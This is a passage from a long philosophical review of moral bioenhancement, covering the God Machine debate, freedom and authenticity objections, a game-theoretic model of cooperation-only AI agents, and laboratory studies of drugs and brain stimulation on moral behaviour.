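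The God Machine resembles Black in Frankfurt's example, who stands by in case Jones decides the wrong way. In *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason*, Persson and Savulescu (2016) say they developed the machine from a "freaky mechanism" that would do Black's job inside a single brain. Like Frankfurt, they think that someone who decides rightly without its help deserves full praise. For most people, the God Machine would be idle nearly all the time. But Black never has to intervene, whereas the God Machine changes the poisoner's mind, and it would be odd to praise the poisoner for sparing his partner.

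### Harris's objection

In Milton's *Paradise Lost*, God says that he made man "sufficient to have stood, though free to fall". The British philosopher John Harris drew his main objection to moral enhancement from this line. In *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, Harris (2010) argued that the ability to stand is worthless without the freedom to fall, because good behaviour is then no longer a choice. "There is no virtue in doing what you must," he wrote. He called the God Machine a million times worse than Milton's God, who at least lets people fall.

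Harris disagreed with Persson and Savulescu, who invented the machine, about someone who stays in a room without knowing that the door is locked. Harris said that she isn't free to leave. Persson and Savulescu agreed, but held that she still *stays* freely, because the lock doesn't affect her deliberation. Suppose she could get up and try the door but doesn't bother, because she wants to stay anyway. They thought it would be peculiar if she stayed freely only when the door she had freely chosen not to try was unlocked.

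Harris (2016), in *Moral Blindness*, answered with cases in which people lose an ability without finding out. A government secretly cancels a man's passport, and he never tries to travel. The God Machine replaces a dying patient's hoarded painkillers with sugar pills, and she dies without reaching for them. The machine erases Harris's Italian while he sleeps, and he never has occasion to speak it again. Harris thought it obvious that all three have lost something.

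Both sides seem to be right. A person can do something freely without being free to do anything else, so the woman in the room stays freely even though she has lost the freedom to leave. But Harris's examples all involve abilities that people have good reason to want. They show that a loss can be real even when the person doesn't know about it, not that losing the ability to torture someone is worth worrying about.

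Harris also argued that if people can be responsible without alternatives, we must give up the principle that "ought" implies "can". Persson and Savulescu replied that the principle requires only that a person can do what she ought to do. The poisoner ought to spare his partner, and he can do that with the machine running. Harris has said that some version of compatibilism is probably right, so he can't object to the machine merely because it makes good behaviour inevitable.

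### What Persson and Savulescu conceded

By 2016, Persson and Savulescu had said that the God Machine takes away people's freedom, and even their ability, to commit the gravest wrongs. They added that it isn't moral enhancement as they define it, because it doesn't improve anyone's motives.

Harris accused Persson and Savulescu of contradicting themselves. In 2008 they had warned that a few people might soon be able to wipe out most of humanity, for example with genetically engineered smallpox. They had called for moral enhancement on a scale that would ensure this didn't happen, and argued that safe and effective enhancement should be compulsory. Harris objected that they were now talking about improving people's motivation, which does not ensure that nobody will carry out such an attack.

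Persson and Savulescu (2016), in *Enharrisment*, replied by distinguishing moral enhancement, which need not reduce freedom, from the God Machine, which does reduce it but might still be justified because freedom has to be weighed against other values such as well-being. This is consistent, but it leaves them with a difficulty. If one person can destroy humanity, making most people kinder isn't enough. Only something like the God Machine could guarantee safety, and they admit that it would reduce freedom.

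They thought this loss was small. Harris had compared living under the machine to selling oneself into slavery, but they preferred to compare it to living under laws. The law already forbids murder, and the machine would make murder "strictly impossible". They acknowledged that this goes further than any law, since people can break laws, but thought the horror of the acts prevented would justify it.

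Harris also complained that the machine would stop people from learning from their moral mistakes. Persson and Savulescu replied that people could still learn from lesser wrongs, such as tax evasion. They quoted Ivan in Dostoevsky's *The Brothers Karamazov*, who describes parents torturing their small daughter and asks why anyone should know good and evil "when it costs so much". In their view, it would be better to prevent the torture, whatever the parents might learn from it.

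### Little Alex

The philosopher Michael Hauskeller has defended a view close to Harris's using the example of Alex, the narrator of Anthony Burgess's novel *A Clockwork Orange*. Alex is a violent young man who undergoes an extreme form of aversion therapy called the Ludovico technique. Afterwards, whenever he starts to consider hurting someone, he feels too sick to go through with it. He is now harmless, but the prison chaplain objects that he can no longer choose. Hauskeller thinks the chaplain has identified a serious loss, and that a similar objection applies to moral enhancement.

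1. A person has moral freedom only if he can do both good and evil.
2. An intervention that reliably makes people behave well takes away their ability to do evil.
3. So it takes away their moral freedom.
4. Moral freedom is so valuable that losing it is worse than the evil it allows.
5. So the intervention makes things worse, even if nobody gets hurt any more.

The chaplain may have misdescribed what happened to Alex. Pugh (2017), in *Moral Bio-enhancement, Freedom, Value and the Parity Principle*, distinguishes freedom of choice, the freedom to decide what to do, from freedom of action, the freedom to do it. Alex can still decide to attack someone but can't carry out his decision, so he has mainly lost freedom of action. A treatment that changed his feelings so that he never decided to attack anyone would take away his freedom of choice. The God Machine is closer to such a treatment because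 it works on the decision itself.

The Irish philosopher John Danaher, who has also compared God with a superintelligence, doubts that moral enhancement has to remove moral freedom. His more interesting reply, to step 4, is that moral freedom has no value on its own. He calls it an "axiological catalyst", something that changes the value of other things, making good deeds better and bad deeds worse. This matches some ordinary judgements. A present means more if nobody forced the giver, and pushing a man off a bridge on purpose is worse than fainting and knocking him off.

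Imagine a town where people do 95 kind deeds and 5 cruel ones in a year. Suppose an unfree kind deed is worth 10 units, an unfree cruel deed is worth −100, and freedom doubles both figures. Freedom adds no value of its own, because doubling the value of an act worth nothing still gives nothing. The machine replaces each cruel deed with a neutral act.

| Arrangement | Kind deeds | Cruel deeds | Total |
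|---|---|---|---|
| No machine, and every deed is free | 95 × 20 = 1,900 | 5 × −200 = −1,000 | 900 |
| Machine, and the kind deeds are no longer free | 95 × 10 = 950 | 0 | 950 |
| Machine, and the kind deeds are still free | 95 × 20 = 1,900 | 0 | 1,900 |

The town is slightly better off if the machine takes away everyone's moral freedom. But with four cruel deeds a year instead of five, the town would score 1,100 without the machine and would be better off left alone. So on Danaher's view, whether losing moral freedom is worse than the evil that freedom allows depends on how much evil there is.

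If kind deeds are still free when the machine doesn't intervene, installing it is clearly better, as the last row shows. Freedom is then a reason to install it, because the cruel deeds it prevents would have been worse for being done freely. The case for the machine therefore depends largely on whether Frankfurt was right about Jones.

Hauskeller could reply that freedom might improve good deeds more than it worsens bad ones. If it tripled the value of kind deeds and made no difference to cruel ones, the town without the machine would score 2,350, and the second arrangement would still score only 950. That would also help the free will defence. But it is hard to see why freedom would add so much to the value of a rescue without making a murder any worse.

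### How much the lost freedom is worth

*The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement*, a review of this debate, quotes the American philosopher David DeGrazia's warning that "we should not exaggerate the value of freedom". DeGrazia imagines a brain chip that makes a man change his mind whenever he forms an intention to rape someone or molest a child. The chip removes his freedom to commit these crimes but doesn't affect anything else he does. DeGrazia thinks this is no great loss. The chip might even leave the man freer overall, since he could otherwise end up in prison.

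On DeGrazia's account, people act freely when they act on desires they identify with, unless they identify with them mainly because of influences they would find alienating on careful reflection. By this standard, most people in a world with the God Machine would act as freely as they do now. The poisoner, though, might well feel alienated if he learned why he had put down the cup.

Harris told Persson and Savulescu that the issue was liberty, not praise, and that decisions are barren if they can't lead to action. Pugh reads him as holding that people are responsible only if their choices make a real difference to the world. Under the God Machine, the partner survives whether or not the poisoner decides to spare him. Pugh connects this with Aristotle's view that living well consists in exercising virtue, not merely having it. If no one's decisions could affect whether people got hurt, no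 one could exercise virtue in the full sense.

Pugh finds two weaknesses in this. First, someone who thinks responsibility requires alternatives could say it is enough for people to control whether they or the machine bring about the good result. Second, on Aristotle's view, living well requires friends, money and other things that criminals can take away. By preventing serious crimes, the machine might protect more people's chances of living well than it damaged.

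Pugh presents critics of such interventions with a dilemma. The freedom they want to protect must be valuable enough to outweigh the harm that the interventions would prevent. But if it is that valuable, we should be horrified by things we already do. Some countries keep people in preventive detention after their sentences end because they might offend again. An American naval prison once painted its holding cells a shade of pink that was supposed to make prisoners less violent, which could be an outrage if taking away the freedom to do wrong made a good life impossible.

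Critics can escape the dilemma if they find a relevant difference between such practices and the God Machine. One possible difference is that a prisoner knows he is in prison and can challenge his detention in court, whereas the poisoner can't challenge what was done to him because he doesn't know that anything happened.

### Living under someone else's power

Robert Sparrow has argued that even people whom the machine never stops would lose some freedom. Pugh explains the idea with a slave whose kind owner always lets him do as he likes. The slave still isn't free, because the owner could stop him at any time. Political philosophers call this domination, which means being subject to someone's power to interfere at will, even if they never use it. This objection doesn't depend on who is right about Frankfurt's Jones, because a law-abiding woman might deserve full praise for everything she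 does and still be subject to the power of whoever controls the machine.

Harris asked who would regulate or review the God Machine. Persson and Savulescu suggested that a democratically elected assembly could do so regularly, by deciding which borderline acts the machine should stop. But some acts, such as killing or torturing innocent people without their consent, would be on a permanent blacklist, and others on a permanent list of acts the machine must allow. If the assembly's members were about to move an act off either list, the machine would intervene in their decision. Persson and Savulescu defended this limit on democracy by pointing out that Hitler came to power democratically.

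Permanent lists would protect citizens from a corrupt assembly, but not from mistakes by whoever wrote the lists or built the machine. Harris thought any such machine would have to think for itself, and might reach monstrous conclusions. It could decide, for example, that sight and sexual pleasure lead people into temptation, and arrange for all future children to be born without either. He said that by Persson and Savulescu's reasoning, these children would be no less free, since they would never know what they were missing.

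Persson and Savulescu were puzzled that people who dislike the God Machine are often comfortable with an all-knowing God and don't complain that God violates their privacy. One might answer that God is perfectly good, while a machine might malfunction. They replied that a God who lets people torture children may not be perfectly good, and that the machine might prove more reliable. This is an effective reply to a believer, but someone who wouldn't trust God or a machine with such power can reject both.

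### When only some people accept the restriction

The God Machine applies to everyone. If people could instead choose whether to accept a restriction, those who accepted it would have to deal with those who didn't. Ao and Wu (2026) study this situation in *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand*, using a mathematical model in which people use AI agents to deal with one another. A "moral AI" in their sense can only cooperate, while an unconstrained AI leaves its user free to cooperate or defect. The restriction limits what the AI does for its user and doesn't change the user's mind.

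The model pairs people at random to play a single Prisoner's Dilemma. For example, two traders might each choose whether to deliver sound goods or cheat. The table shows what one trader earns, using the numbers in Ao and Wu's illustration.

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| She cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| She defects | 5 | 1 |

Some people are selfish and care only about these earnings. Others are conditional cooperators, who get 3 extra units of satisfaction when both sides cooperate, so they value mutual cooperation at 6 and prefer it to cheating a cooperative partner, which gives them 5. Nobody can see which type another person is, but everyone knows how common each type is. Both AIs are free. Before acting, each person sees which AI the other has chosen.

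Without AI, cooperators cooperate only if they make up at least half the population. Otherwise they are too likely to meet someone selfish, so everyone defects and gets 1. A moral AI changes this by making its user's cooperation credible. Suppose nobody has one yet, and a cooperator is considering it. When she meets another cooperator, her result rises from 1 to 6, a gain of 5. When she meets a selfish person, it falls from 1 to 0, a loss of 1. If *x* is the share of cooperators, adopting the AI benefits her on average when 5*x* is greater than 1 − *x*, or *x* is above one sixth. So when *x* is between one sixth and one half, moral AI produces cooperation that would not otherwise happen.

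Selfish people never choose the moral AI in this version of the model, because they would rather keep the option to cheat. If a third of the population are cooperators, the model implies that 60% of cooperators adopt it. Cooperators then earn 1.16 on average, not counting their extra satisfaction, while selfish people earn 1.8 because they can exploit everyone who has a moral AI. Ao and Wu assume that the type with higher earnings becomes more common over time, so the share of cooperators falls towards one sixth and use of the moral AI falls towards zero. Without the AI, both types would earn 1 and the share of cooperators would stay at a third.

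Ao and Wu also relaxed some of these assumptions. If people can see each other's AI only 80% of the time, the decline stops earlier, when about 21% of the population are cooperators, because a commitment is less useful when others can't see it. If the restriction fails 10% of the time, the decline continues until about 15.5% are cooperators. Users still benefit from looking committed and can sometimes protect themselves, so they keep using the AI for longer.

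These results come from a model, not from observations of real people. The model leaves out reputation and repeated dealings, which often make cheating unprofitable. It also gives no reason to expect the God Machine to have the same effect, because if everyone had to use a moral AI, nobody could exploit anyone and both types would earn 3.

People might reach the same result voluntarily if they could refuse to deal with one another. In another version of the model, each person sees the other's AI before deciding whether to interact, and if either declines, both get a fixed payoff between 0 and 3. Everyone might then choose the moral AI and turn away anyone who hadn't. Even selfish people would adopt it, because otherwise nobody would trade with them, and cooperators would no longer be at a disadvantage. But the model also allows stable patterns in which selfish people still earn more than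 cooperators, and none in which cooperators earn more.

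## Changing people's motives: evidence, authenticity and consent

The God Machine would leave the poisoner's hatred of his partner unchanged. If someone could weaken that hatred, nobody would need to watch him. In *Moral Enhancement*, Douglas (2008) defends changes of this kind. Douglas says a person morally enhances herself if she changes herself in a way that she can reasonably expect to give her better motives, taken together, than she would otherwise have had.

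### Emotions that get in the way

People disagree about which motives are good. Some admire sympathy most, while others admire acting on correct reasoning. More sympathy might improve a callous man but not a nurse who already feels too much. Douglas avoids this dispute by looking for "counter-moral emotions", which are bad motives on any plausible view or interfere with all the good ones. One example is an aversion to certain racial groups. A manager who has it may misjudge job applicants without noticing and feel less sympathy for some of them. Another is the impulse to violent aggression, although that can be needed when someone attacks a stranger. Douglas therefore claims only that weakening such emotions would improve some people in some circumstances.

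Douglas's main case is Smith, a man with some bad motives who could take a pill to weaken the emotions behind them. Douglas compares him with Jones, who could get the same result by reflecting and working on herself. Jones clearly has a reason to do so, partly because other people would benefit, and others would also benefit if Smith took the pill. The pill's unnaturalness is a weak objection, since most medicine is unnatural too. The argument works for Smith, partly because Douglas stipulates that the pill has no side effects and that nobody makes him take it.

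Harris doubts that anyone could weaken racism by altering emotions directly. He argues that a fear of spiders may not depend on beliefs, but prejudice usually involves false ones, which evidence can correct. In *Moral Enhancement via Direct Emotion Modulation*, Douglas defends the direct approach against this objection. Each may be right about different people. A man who sincerely rejects racism but still tenses up when a black stranger sits beside him may have no false belief left to correct.

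### The argument from catastrophe

Douglas argues that moral enhancement is permissible, and Persson and Savulescu (2011) argue in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right* that it is urgent. Humans evolved in small groups, with tools that affected only their immediate surroundings. According to the summary of their case in *Towards a systematic evaluation of moral bioenhancement*, we still care far more about the near future and the people close to us than about distant strangers. Persson and Savulescu had already warned that a few people could use certain weapons to destroy everyone else, and they think this bias leaves us unfit to handle such weapons.

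Persson and Savulescu argue that it is easier to harm people than to help them. Almost any driver could kill several people today by driving into a crowd, but most will never have the chance to save that many at once. A life is like a house of cards, which falls if someone removes a single card. Persson and Savulescu want to strengthen altruism and the sense of justice, which they think have a biological basis. They doubt that education is enough, since people have improved so little morally since the time of Socrates and the Buddha, so they also look to biomedical techniques, though they admit these may arrive too late.

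In *Better Living Through Chemistry?*, Sparrow replies that war and climate change have political and economic causes, and that some societies have coped with such threats for long periods without altering anyone's brain. He also asks why people who can't be trusted with existing technology should be trusted with the technology to alter brains. A government could use it to make citizens docile, which is probably easier than making them good.

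Fabiano (2018), in *Probing the risks of moral enhancement*, warns that a drug that makes individuals more cooperative might strengthen their attachment to their own group and so increase conflict between groups. That would worsen one of the main problems Persson and Savulescu want to solve.

### What drugs and brain stimulation have done

No treatment has yet changed anyone the way the overnight alteration changed the imaginary official, but researchers have changed some moral judgements and choices in the laboratory.

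The best-known experiment, by Molly Crockett and colleagues in 2010, used citalopram, an antidepressant that prolongs the action of serotonin in the brain. NEJM Clinician reports that the study had 24 healthy volunteers. Each took citalopram, a placebo and atomoxetine, which acts on a different brain chemical, and neither they nor the experimenters knew which they were taking. Siegel and Crockett (2013) explain in *How serotonin shapes moral judgment and behavior* that citalopram made people less willing to approve of harming one person to save several, but only when the harm was vivid and personal, such as pushing a man in front of a runaway trolley. It also made them less likely to reject unfair offers in a bargaining game where a rejection left both players with nothing.

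The drug hardly affected the moral judgements of people who scored low on empathy, who might seem to need it most. It is also unclear whether the others' judgement improved. Someone who thinks five lives matter more than one would say it got worse. *Normal Human Variation* points out that the dilemmas were hypothetical and often had no agreed answer.

In *Dissociable Effects of Serotonin and Dopamine on the Valuation of Harm*, Crockett, Siegel and colleagues (2015) gave 89 volunteers either citalopram or a placebo and asked them to choose between earning more money and sparing someone electric shocks. The money and shocks were real. Some of the shocks were for a stranger and others for the volunteers themselves. The table shows how much money the volunteers would give up to prevent one shock.

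| Who would get the shock | Placebo | Citalopram |
|---|---|---|
| The volunteer | 35p | 60p |
| A stranger | 44p | 73p |

Citalopram raised both figures by a similar amount, so it seems to have made people more averse to pain in general, not less selfish. Even so, people on citalopram chose to give the stranger 35 fewer shocks, on average, over the whole task. In a companion study with 86 volunteers, those who took levodopa, which raises dopamine levels, chose to give the stranger about ten more shocks.

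Oxytocin once looked more promising. *Oxytocin-Trust Link in Oxytocin-Sensitive Participants and Those Without Autistic Traits* describes a 2005 experiment in which an investor decided how much money to send to a second player. The experimenters tripled the sum, and the second player decided how much to send back. Investors who had inhaled oxytocin sent more, apparently because they were more trusting.

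Other researchers could not reproduce this. *Oxytocin—a social peptide?* (Leng, Leng and Ludwig, 2022) cites a 2015 review that counted six failed attempts. The senior author of the original study then helped plan a large replication, and its 2020 report concluded that the general claim that oxytocin increases trust was no longer tenable. *Failed Replication of Oxytocin Effects on Trust* (Lane, Mikolajczak and colleagues, 2015) reports two failed attempts to reproduce another result, that oxytocin affected whether people sealed an envelope containing confidential information about themselves. These studies rule out a large effect but not a small one. A meta-analysis cited in *The Role of Oxytocin and Vasopressin in People with Borderline Personality Disorder* found that oxytocin increased trust within a person's own group but not towards outsiders. That finding, if correct, fits Fabiano's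 warning.

In a more encouraging study, *Beyond attention* (April 2026), Kappes, Cohn and colleagues gave 151 healthy adults methylphenidate (sold as Ritalin), atomoxetine or a placebo. Each person then rolled a die 25 times in private and could earn £1 for every win they reported. Honest players would report winning about half their rolls. The placebo group reported winning 61%, which suggests that they lied on 22% of the rolls they lost. The researchers estimated that this share was 14% for atomoxetine and 6% for methylphenidate.

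Only the difference between methylphenidate and the placebo was statistically significant, and each group had only about 50 people. Changes in mood or attention didn't explain the result. People on methylphenidate didn't give significantly more to charity, so they seem to have become more honest without becoming more generous. In another study, lorazepam had no significant effect on moral attitudes or judgments (Martinez, Wei and colleagues, 2025, *Acute lorazepam administration does not significantly affect moral attitudes or judgments*).

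Brain stimulation comes closest to the official's case. *Neuroanatomy and Neurophysiology of the Corrupt-Prone Brain*, a 2026 review, reports that altering activity in part of the prefrontal cortex can affect how strongly people resist bribery. A technique that could strengthen this resistance might also weaken it. *Moral Enhancement Using Non-invasive Brain Stimulation* concludes that stimulation affects only specific capacities, and not always in the desired direction. For example, more empathy might make people kinder to their own group but more vengeful towards others.

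Many people who take psychedelics say the experience changed their values. In *Effects of psilocybin on personality, psychiatric symptoms, and values*, Kerr-Gaffney, Myrtle and colleagues (2026) gave 89 healthy volunteers a placebo or one of two doses of psilocybin, the active ingredient of magic mushrooms. Twelve weeks later, the volunteers rated how much their concern for others had changed, from −2 (much less) to 2 (much more). The averages were 0.15 for the placebo, 0.53 for the lower dose and 0.66 for the higher one. But the volunteers could probably tell whether they had taken psilocybin, and might have expected it to change them. Questionnaires on empathy and social responsibility, completed before and after treatment, showed no difference between the groups.

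*Catalyst for change*, a systematic review, includes a trial in which psilocybin increased emotional empathy but did not affect moral decisions. *Effects of psychedelic use on authoritarian attitudes revisited* (Simonsson, Lyons and colleagues, 2026) tested an earlier suggestion that psychedelics make people less authoritarian. It found no significant change among 269 people who took psychedelics on their own initiative, 28 healthy volunteers or 59 patients with depression, half of whom received an ordinary antidepressant instead. The participants were not very authoritarian to begin with, so there was little room for a decrease.

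### Whether this is moral improvement

Sparrow would deny that results like these show anyone becoming more moral. A sedative gas can stop an assault, and a whisky can give a man the courage to do the right thing, but neither makes anyone a better person. Sparrow thinks moral improvement requires getting better at acting for the right reasons. Someone who helps a stranger because he is in need would not have felt the same urge to help if he had been fine. To improve people morally, a drug that gives courage would have to make them brave only when the cause was just.

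By this standard, if methylphenidate also made someone less willing to lie to a murderer about where his victim was hiding, it would have reduced lying in general, not just dishonesty. Harris and Sarah Chan raised a similar worry about citalopram. They asked whether Jasper Schuringa would still have overpowered a terrorist on a plane if a drug had made him more averse to harming people. *Normal Human Variation* replies that nearly everyone agrees Schuringa did right, and that the experiments don't show that citalopram affects judgement in such clear cases.

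Sparrow's objection has less force against Douglas's proposal. Removing a man's rage gives him no new urge that could lead him to act wrongly, and may let him notice reasons he would otherwise miss. Sparrow accepts that this might make him more responsive to reasons, but adds that if he does right because of a drug, we should be less ready to say that he acted *for* those reasons. This seems too strict. If a judge takes an aspirin for a headache and then decides a case on the evidence, the evidence is still her reason, even if the aspirin helped.

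### Whether the new motives are one's own

If the official finds out what the shaper did to her, she might complain that her honesty isn't hers, or that she did nothing to earn it. These are different complaints about authenticity, which means that a person's traits and choices are their own. A woman who has always been even-tempered didn't earn that trait, but it is hers. A shy man who has spent years learning to be jolly at parties has earned his jolliness, yet may feel that he is putting on an act.

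Whether someone has earned a trait affects how much credit she deserves for it, but not having earned it is a weak reason to refuse it. Douglas allows that it might be better for Smith to improve himself by effort. But Smith is only deciding whether to take the pill, and he can still make an effort if he takes it. If he enjoys acting on better motives, he may even try harder.

A more serious complaint is that the trait isn't one's own. The usual reply is that nobody chooses her temperament or early upbringing, and that people make the resulting traits their own by endorsing them. The official could do this too, if she thought about her honesty and wanted to keep it. But the shaper may also have produced her endorsement, and a competent one would, because free will on Frankfurt's account requires it.

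Douglas suggests another answer, in which each person has a true self and a "brute" self that can get in its way. The mechanisms that produce racial aversion and impulsive aggression plausibly belong to the brute self, so suppressing them would leave the true self freer. This fits a man who is ashamed of his temper quite well, but it is less convincing for a man who is proud of his, because we would be calling his aggression alien to him merely because we disapprove of it.

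The American philosopher Michael Sandel objects that enhancement shows too little willingness to accept what we have been given. Douglas replies that bad motives are surely among the things people should not accept about themselves.

### Going around a person's reason

Even someone who endorses a motive may object to how she got it. The legal scholars Christoph Bublitz and Reinhard Merkel distinguish influences that a person perceives and can process mentally, such as arguments, from interventions that act directly on her brain. Direct interventions bypass her control over her own mind, which Bublitz and Merkel think makes them harder to justify.

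Sparrow, following the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, bases a similar distinction on how the people involved treat each other. Moral education works mostly through language, and a teacher must be ready to give reasons for what she teaches. Her pupil can answer back and might change the teacher's mind. Someone who alters another person with a drug treats that person as an object, and the only question is whether the drug works. Sparrow thinks the difference would remain even if teaching and the drug had the same effect on the brain.

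One reply is that upbringing bypasses reason too. Parents praise, scold and set an example long before a child can assess their reasons. Sparrow acknowledges that Habermas may have underestimated how much of moral education is simple conditioning, but answers that parents must still be able to justify what they taught, even if the child can't yet ask. That is a real difference in how parents regard the child, but not in how the lesson works. A surgeon who explained an implant honestly and answered every question would also be ready to justify it.

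Farah Focquaert and Maartje Schermer have suggested that what matters is whether the person takes an active part in the change or merely undergoes it. This explains why a child's upbringing becomes less troubling as she grows old enough to argue. It also allows for mixed cases. *Moral enhancement and cheapened achievement* discusses psychedelics used alongside psychotherapy, where a drug might help someone see things differently but leaves her to decide what to make of the experience.

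Harris thinks people must be able to defend their moral convictions. *Smarter Than Thou, Holier Than Thou* quotes him as saying that it would never be enough to answer, "I just felt like it." Persson and Savulescu reply that effective moral bioenhancement presupposes moral reasoning. A man given a drug that makes him more altruistic still has to work out who needs his help. But he may be unable to explain why he now cares so much, except by pointing to the drug. To satisfy Harris, he would have to find his own reasons for caring.

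### Voluntary and compulsory enhancement

Smith chooses his pill, but Persson and Savulescu wanted moral enhancement to be compulsory. The philosopher Vojin Rakić agrees with them that moral enhancement is important and that knowing what is right isn't enough, since people often do wrong out of weakness of will. But he thinks enhancement should be voluntary, and accuses them of a "survival-at-any-cost bias". He argues that enhancement doesn't reduce people's freedom if they choose it freely.

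That doesn't quite follow, since a man who freely joins the army for ten years is not free to leave after two. But he has much less to complain of than a conscript, and someone who chooses to change her motives likewise has much less to complain of than someone whose motives are changed without her consent.

A more practical problem with voluntary enhancement is that it suits weak-willed people, who already want to behave better, but not malicious people, who don't. Suppose one person in a million would destroy humanity if they could, which is 8,000 people in a world of eight billion. Even if 99% of the population volunteered, most of the 8,000 would probably be among those who refused. If everyone had to take a treatment that worked 99.9% of the time, about eight of the 8,000 would still be dangerous.

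So compulsion would help, but even that might not be enough, and the example assumes a far better treatment than any that exists. *Moral Enhancement Using Non-invasive Brain Stimulation* similarly criticises the case for compulsion for assuming that one intervention could improve all moral decisions. Forcing citalopram on everyone would be hard to justify when even experts disagree about whether it improves moral judgement.

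People who volunteer for the treatment might also become easier to exploit. Douglas imagines two fishermen, Jack and Jim, who agree to limit their catch. Jim is selfish and can tell what Jack's motives are. If Jack is going to overfish, Jim does best to hold back, because otherwise the stock will collapse. If Jack becomes honest, Jim does better by overfishing. But Douglas shows that with slightly different payoffs, one person's honesty gives the other a reason to be honest too. The risk of exploitation is therefore not enough to justify making everyone take the treatment.

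### Consent before and approval afterwards

Ulysses wanted to hear the Sirens without steering his ship towards them, so he had his crew tie him to the mast and ignore any later order to release him. Sparrow accepts that people may similarly use drugs to control their own future behaviour. He says that this is at worst the tyranny of an earlier self over a later one, and that we think people are entitled to exercise such control within limits. An official who knew she was easily tempted could bind herself by asking for treatment.

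A woman who agrees to a treatment that permanently changes her motives is in a different position from Ulysses. He wanted to get home both before he heard the Sirens and after he had sailed past them, so his crew overruled only a passing desire. She may never return to the point of view from which she agreed to the change, and she is deciding for someone whose values she doesn't yet share. People do make decisions like this, for example when they have children or join a religious order, but they can usually talk to others who have done it and change their plans along the way.

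If the shaper changed the official without asking anyone, she may still be glad of it afterwards. Her approval means little if the alteration would have produced it whether or not the change was good for her. For example, if the shaper had made her love bribes, she would be glad of that. Her approval means more if she is judging by standards she already had. If she always believed officials should be impartial, and the shaper weakened only her greed, her approval would be some evidence that the change was good for her, though it still wouldn't give the shaper permission after the fact.

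People can also improve in ways they would have refused. Douglas describes a neo-Nazi who goes to an anti-Semitic rally, is unexpectedly sickened by his fellow protesters and comes home hating Jews far less. That morning he would have refused a pill with the same effect. His motives are clearly better, even though he went for racist reasons. But he changed because of what he saw, and nobody imposed the change on him. If someone had slipped the pill into his coffee, he might have ended up with the same motives, but without any new insight into his fellow protesters.

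### Whether the same person remains

If an alteration is deep enough, one may wonder whether the person who benefits is still the same person. Douglas doubts that weakening an emotion could replace one person with another, because people sometimes change dramatically after a trauma and we still regard them as the same people. Weakening an emotion might still change traits central to how Smith sees himself. But Douglas thinks people have reason to preserve such traits only if those traits are valuable in some way, and Smith's bad motives may have no value.

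This seems right for one bad temper but less so for a whole character. Fabiano discusses "deep moral enhancement", which would change people's fundamental dispositions enough to solve problems such as the threat of nuclear war. Many of us would like to live in a more cooperative society, but Fabiano argues that this wish would be only partly fulfilled if radically altered versions of ourselves lived in it instead. Fabiano still considers deep enhancement extremely desirable, as long as it follows a framework based on the virtues, which would help preserve people's identities and keep their traits in balance.

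Fabiano also warns that changes to motivation tend to reinforce themselves and may be irreversible. If a headache drug keeps a woman awake, she still wants to sleep, so she complains and her doctor changes the prescription. But if a drug makes her far too trusting, she may trust the people who tell her it is working well, and may even agree to a higher dose. The change could then last even if it were physically reversible, because she would no longer want to reverse it.

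One precaution would be to use treatments that wear off, and to wait until the effects have gone before asking people whether they want to continue. A single dose of citalopram would allow this. But the precaution leaves the decision to the unaltered self, who may be the wrong judge. If the neo-Nazi's tolerance had come from a drug, he might hate Jews again the next morning and refuse a second dose.

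## Improving moral judgement versus installing moral conclusions

Someone who gives a neo-Nazi a drug that makes him hate Jews less has already decided what he ought to feel. A superintelligence could instead try to help people notice facts, reason more carefully and imagine other people's lives, and then let them draw their own conclusions.

Schaefer (2015), in *Direct vs. Indirect Moral Enhancement*, distinguishes direct enhancement, which aims to bring people's beliefs, motives or acts into line with what the enhancer thinks is right, from indirect enhancement, which aims to make people more reliable at finding and doing what is right, without specifying what that is. A shaper that gave the official the conviction that bribery is wrong would be enhancing her directly. If it only improved her ability to foresee what happens when unsafe buildings get permits, it would be enhancing her indirectly,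 and it would have to accept whatever she concluded.

The distinction depends partly on the shaper's purpose. Suppose a shaper wants people to be more altruistic and discovers that logic lessons have this effect. The lessons are still direct enhancement if the shaper chooses them for the conclusions they produce.

Gaus explains in *Active participation in one's own moral enhancement* that Focquaert and Schermer use "direct" and "indirect" differently, calling an intervention direct if it targets the brain and indirect if it targets the mind. A drug that improved people's logic would be direct in their sense and indirect in Schaefer's, while propaganda would be the reverse.

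### Disagreement and error

Schaefer's main argument comes from *On Liberty*, by the nineteenth-century philosopher John Stuart Mill. Mill distinguished between presuming an opinion is true because it has survived every challenge and assuming it is true in order to prevent challenges. Direct enhancement of a whole society would prevent challenges. If it worked, hardly anyone would still disagree with the enhancer, so hardly anyone could point out the enhancer's mistakes.

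Persson and Savulescu try to avoid controversy by choosing traits that nearly everyone approves of, such as altruism and a sense of justice. Schaefer replies that people stop agreeing once these traits are specified in detail. An enhancer who strengthens people's sense of justice has to decide what justice requires and how far it should yield to altruism when the two conflict. This objection is weaker against reducing racial aversion, and Schaefer doesn't apply it to individuals like Douglas's Smith, who takes a pill to improve his own motives. Schaefer would let people enhance themselves directly, because someone who seeks out treatment is acting on her own considered judgement.

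If direct enhancement prevented a nuclear war but ended moral progress, the result would still be better than no society at all. Mill anticipated this kind of argument, pointing out that even the wise Roman emperor Marcus Aurelius persecuted Christians because he thought social order depended on it. People who suppress dissent often believe that disaster will follow if they don't, and suppression makes it harder to discover that they were wrong. This is a good reason to distrust such claims, but some of them could be true. Schaefer concedes that the survival of humanity might justify direct enhancement.

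Dissent also gives people a reason to think. Someone whose conclusions a shaper has installed may still appear to reason, but the shaper has "rigged the game". Staging debates between people who secretly agree wouldn't help much, because nobody would seriously consider that they might be wrong. Schaefer also ranks beliefs by whose will they come from. It is best to hold a belief because of reasons, second best because of one's own nature, and worst because another agent wanted one to hold it.

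Indirect enhancement might eventually reduce disagreement too. If careful reasoning leads towards the truth, people who reason carefully should agree more often. But they could still notice an error the shaper made, which the official could not do if the shaper had simply given her its opinions.

An indirect enhancer can test whether people have become better at spotting contradictions, but not whether their moral views have improved. To test that, it would have to compare their views with its own, which would make the enhancement direct.

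### Six capacities

Schaefer and Savulescu (2016), in *Procedural Moral Enhancement*, propose six capacities that an indirect enhancer might improve. They call their approach procedural because it assesses how people reach their moral judgements, not what they conclude. They adapt it from a 1951 paper by the American philosopher John Rawls, who described a "competent judge" of moral questions without saying which principles such a judge would accept.

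- Logical competence is the ability to draw valid inferences and spot contradictions. A voter may think that all corrupt politicians deserve punishment, that her favourite politician is mildly corrupt, and that her favourite doesn't deserve punishment. She has to give up one of these views.
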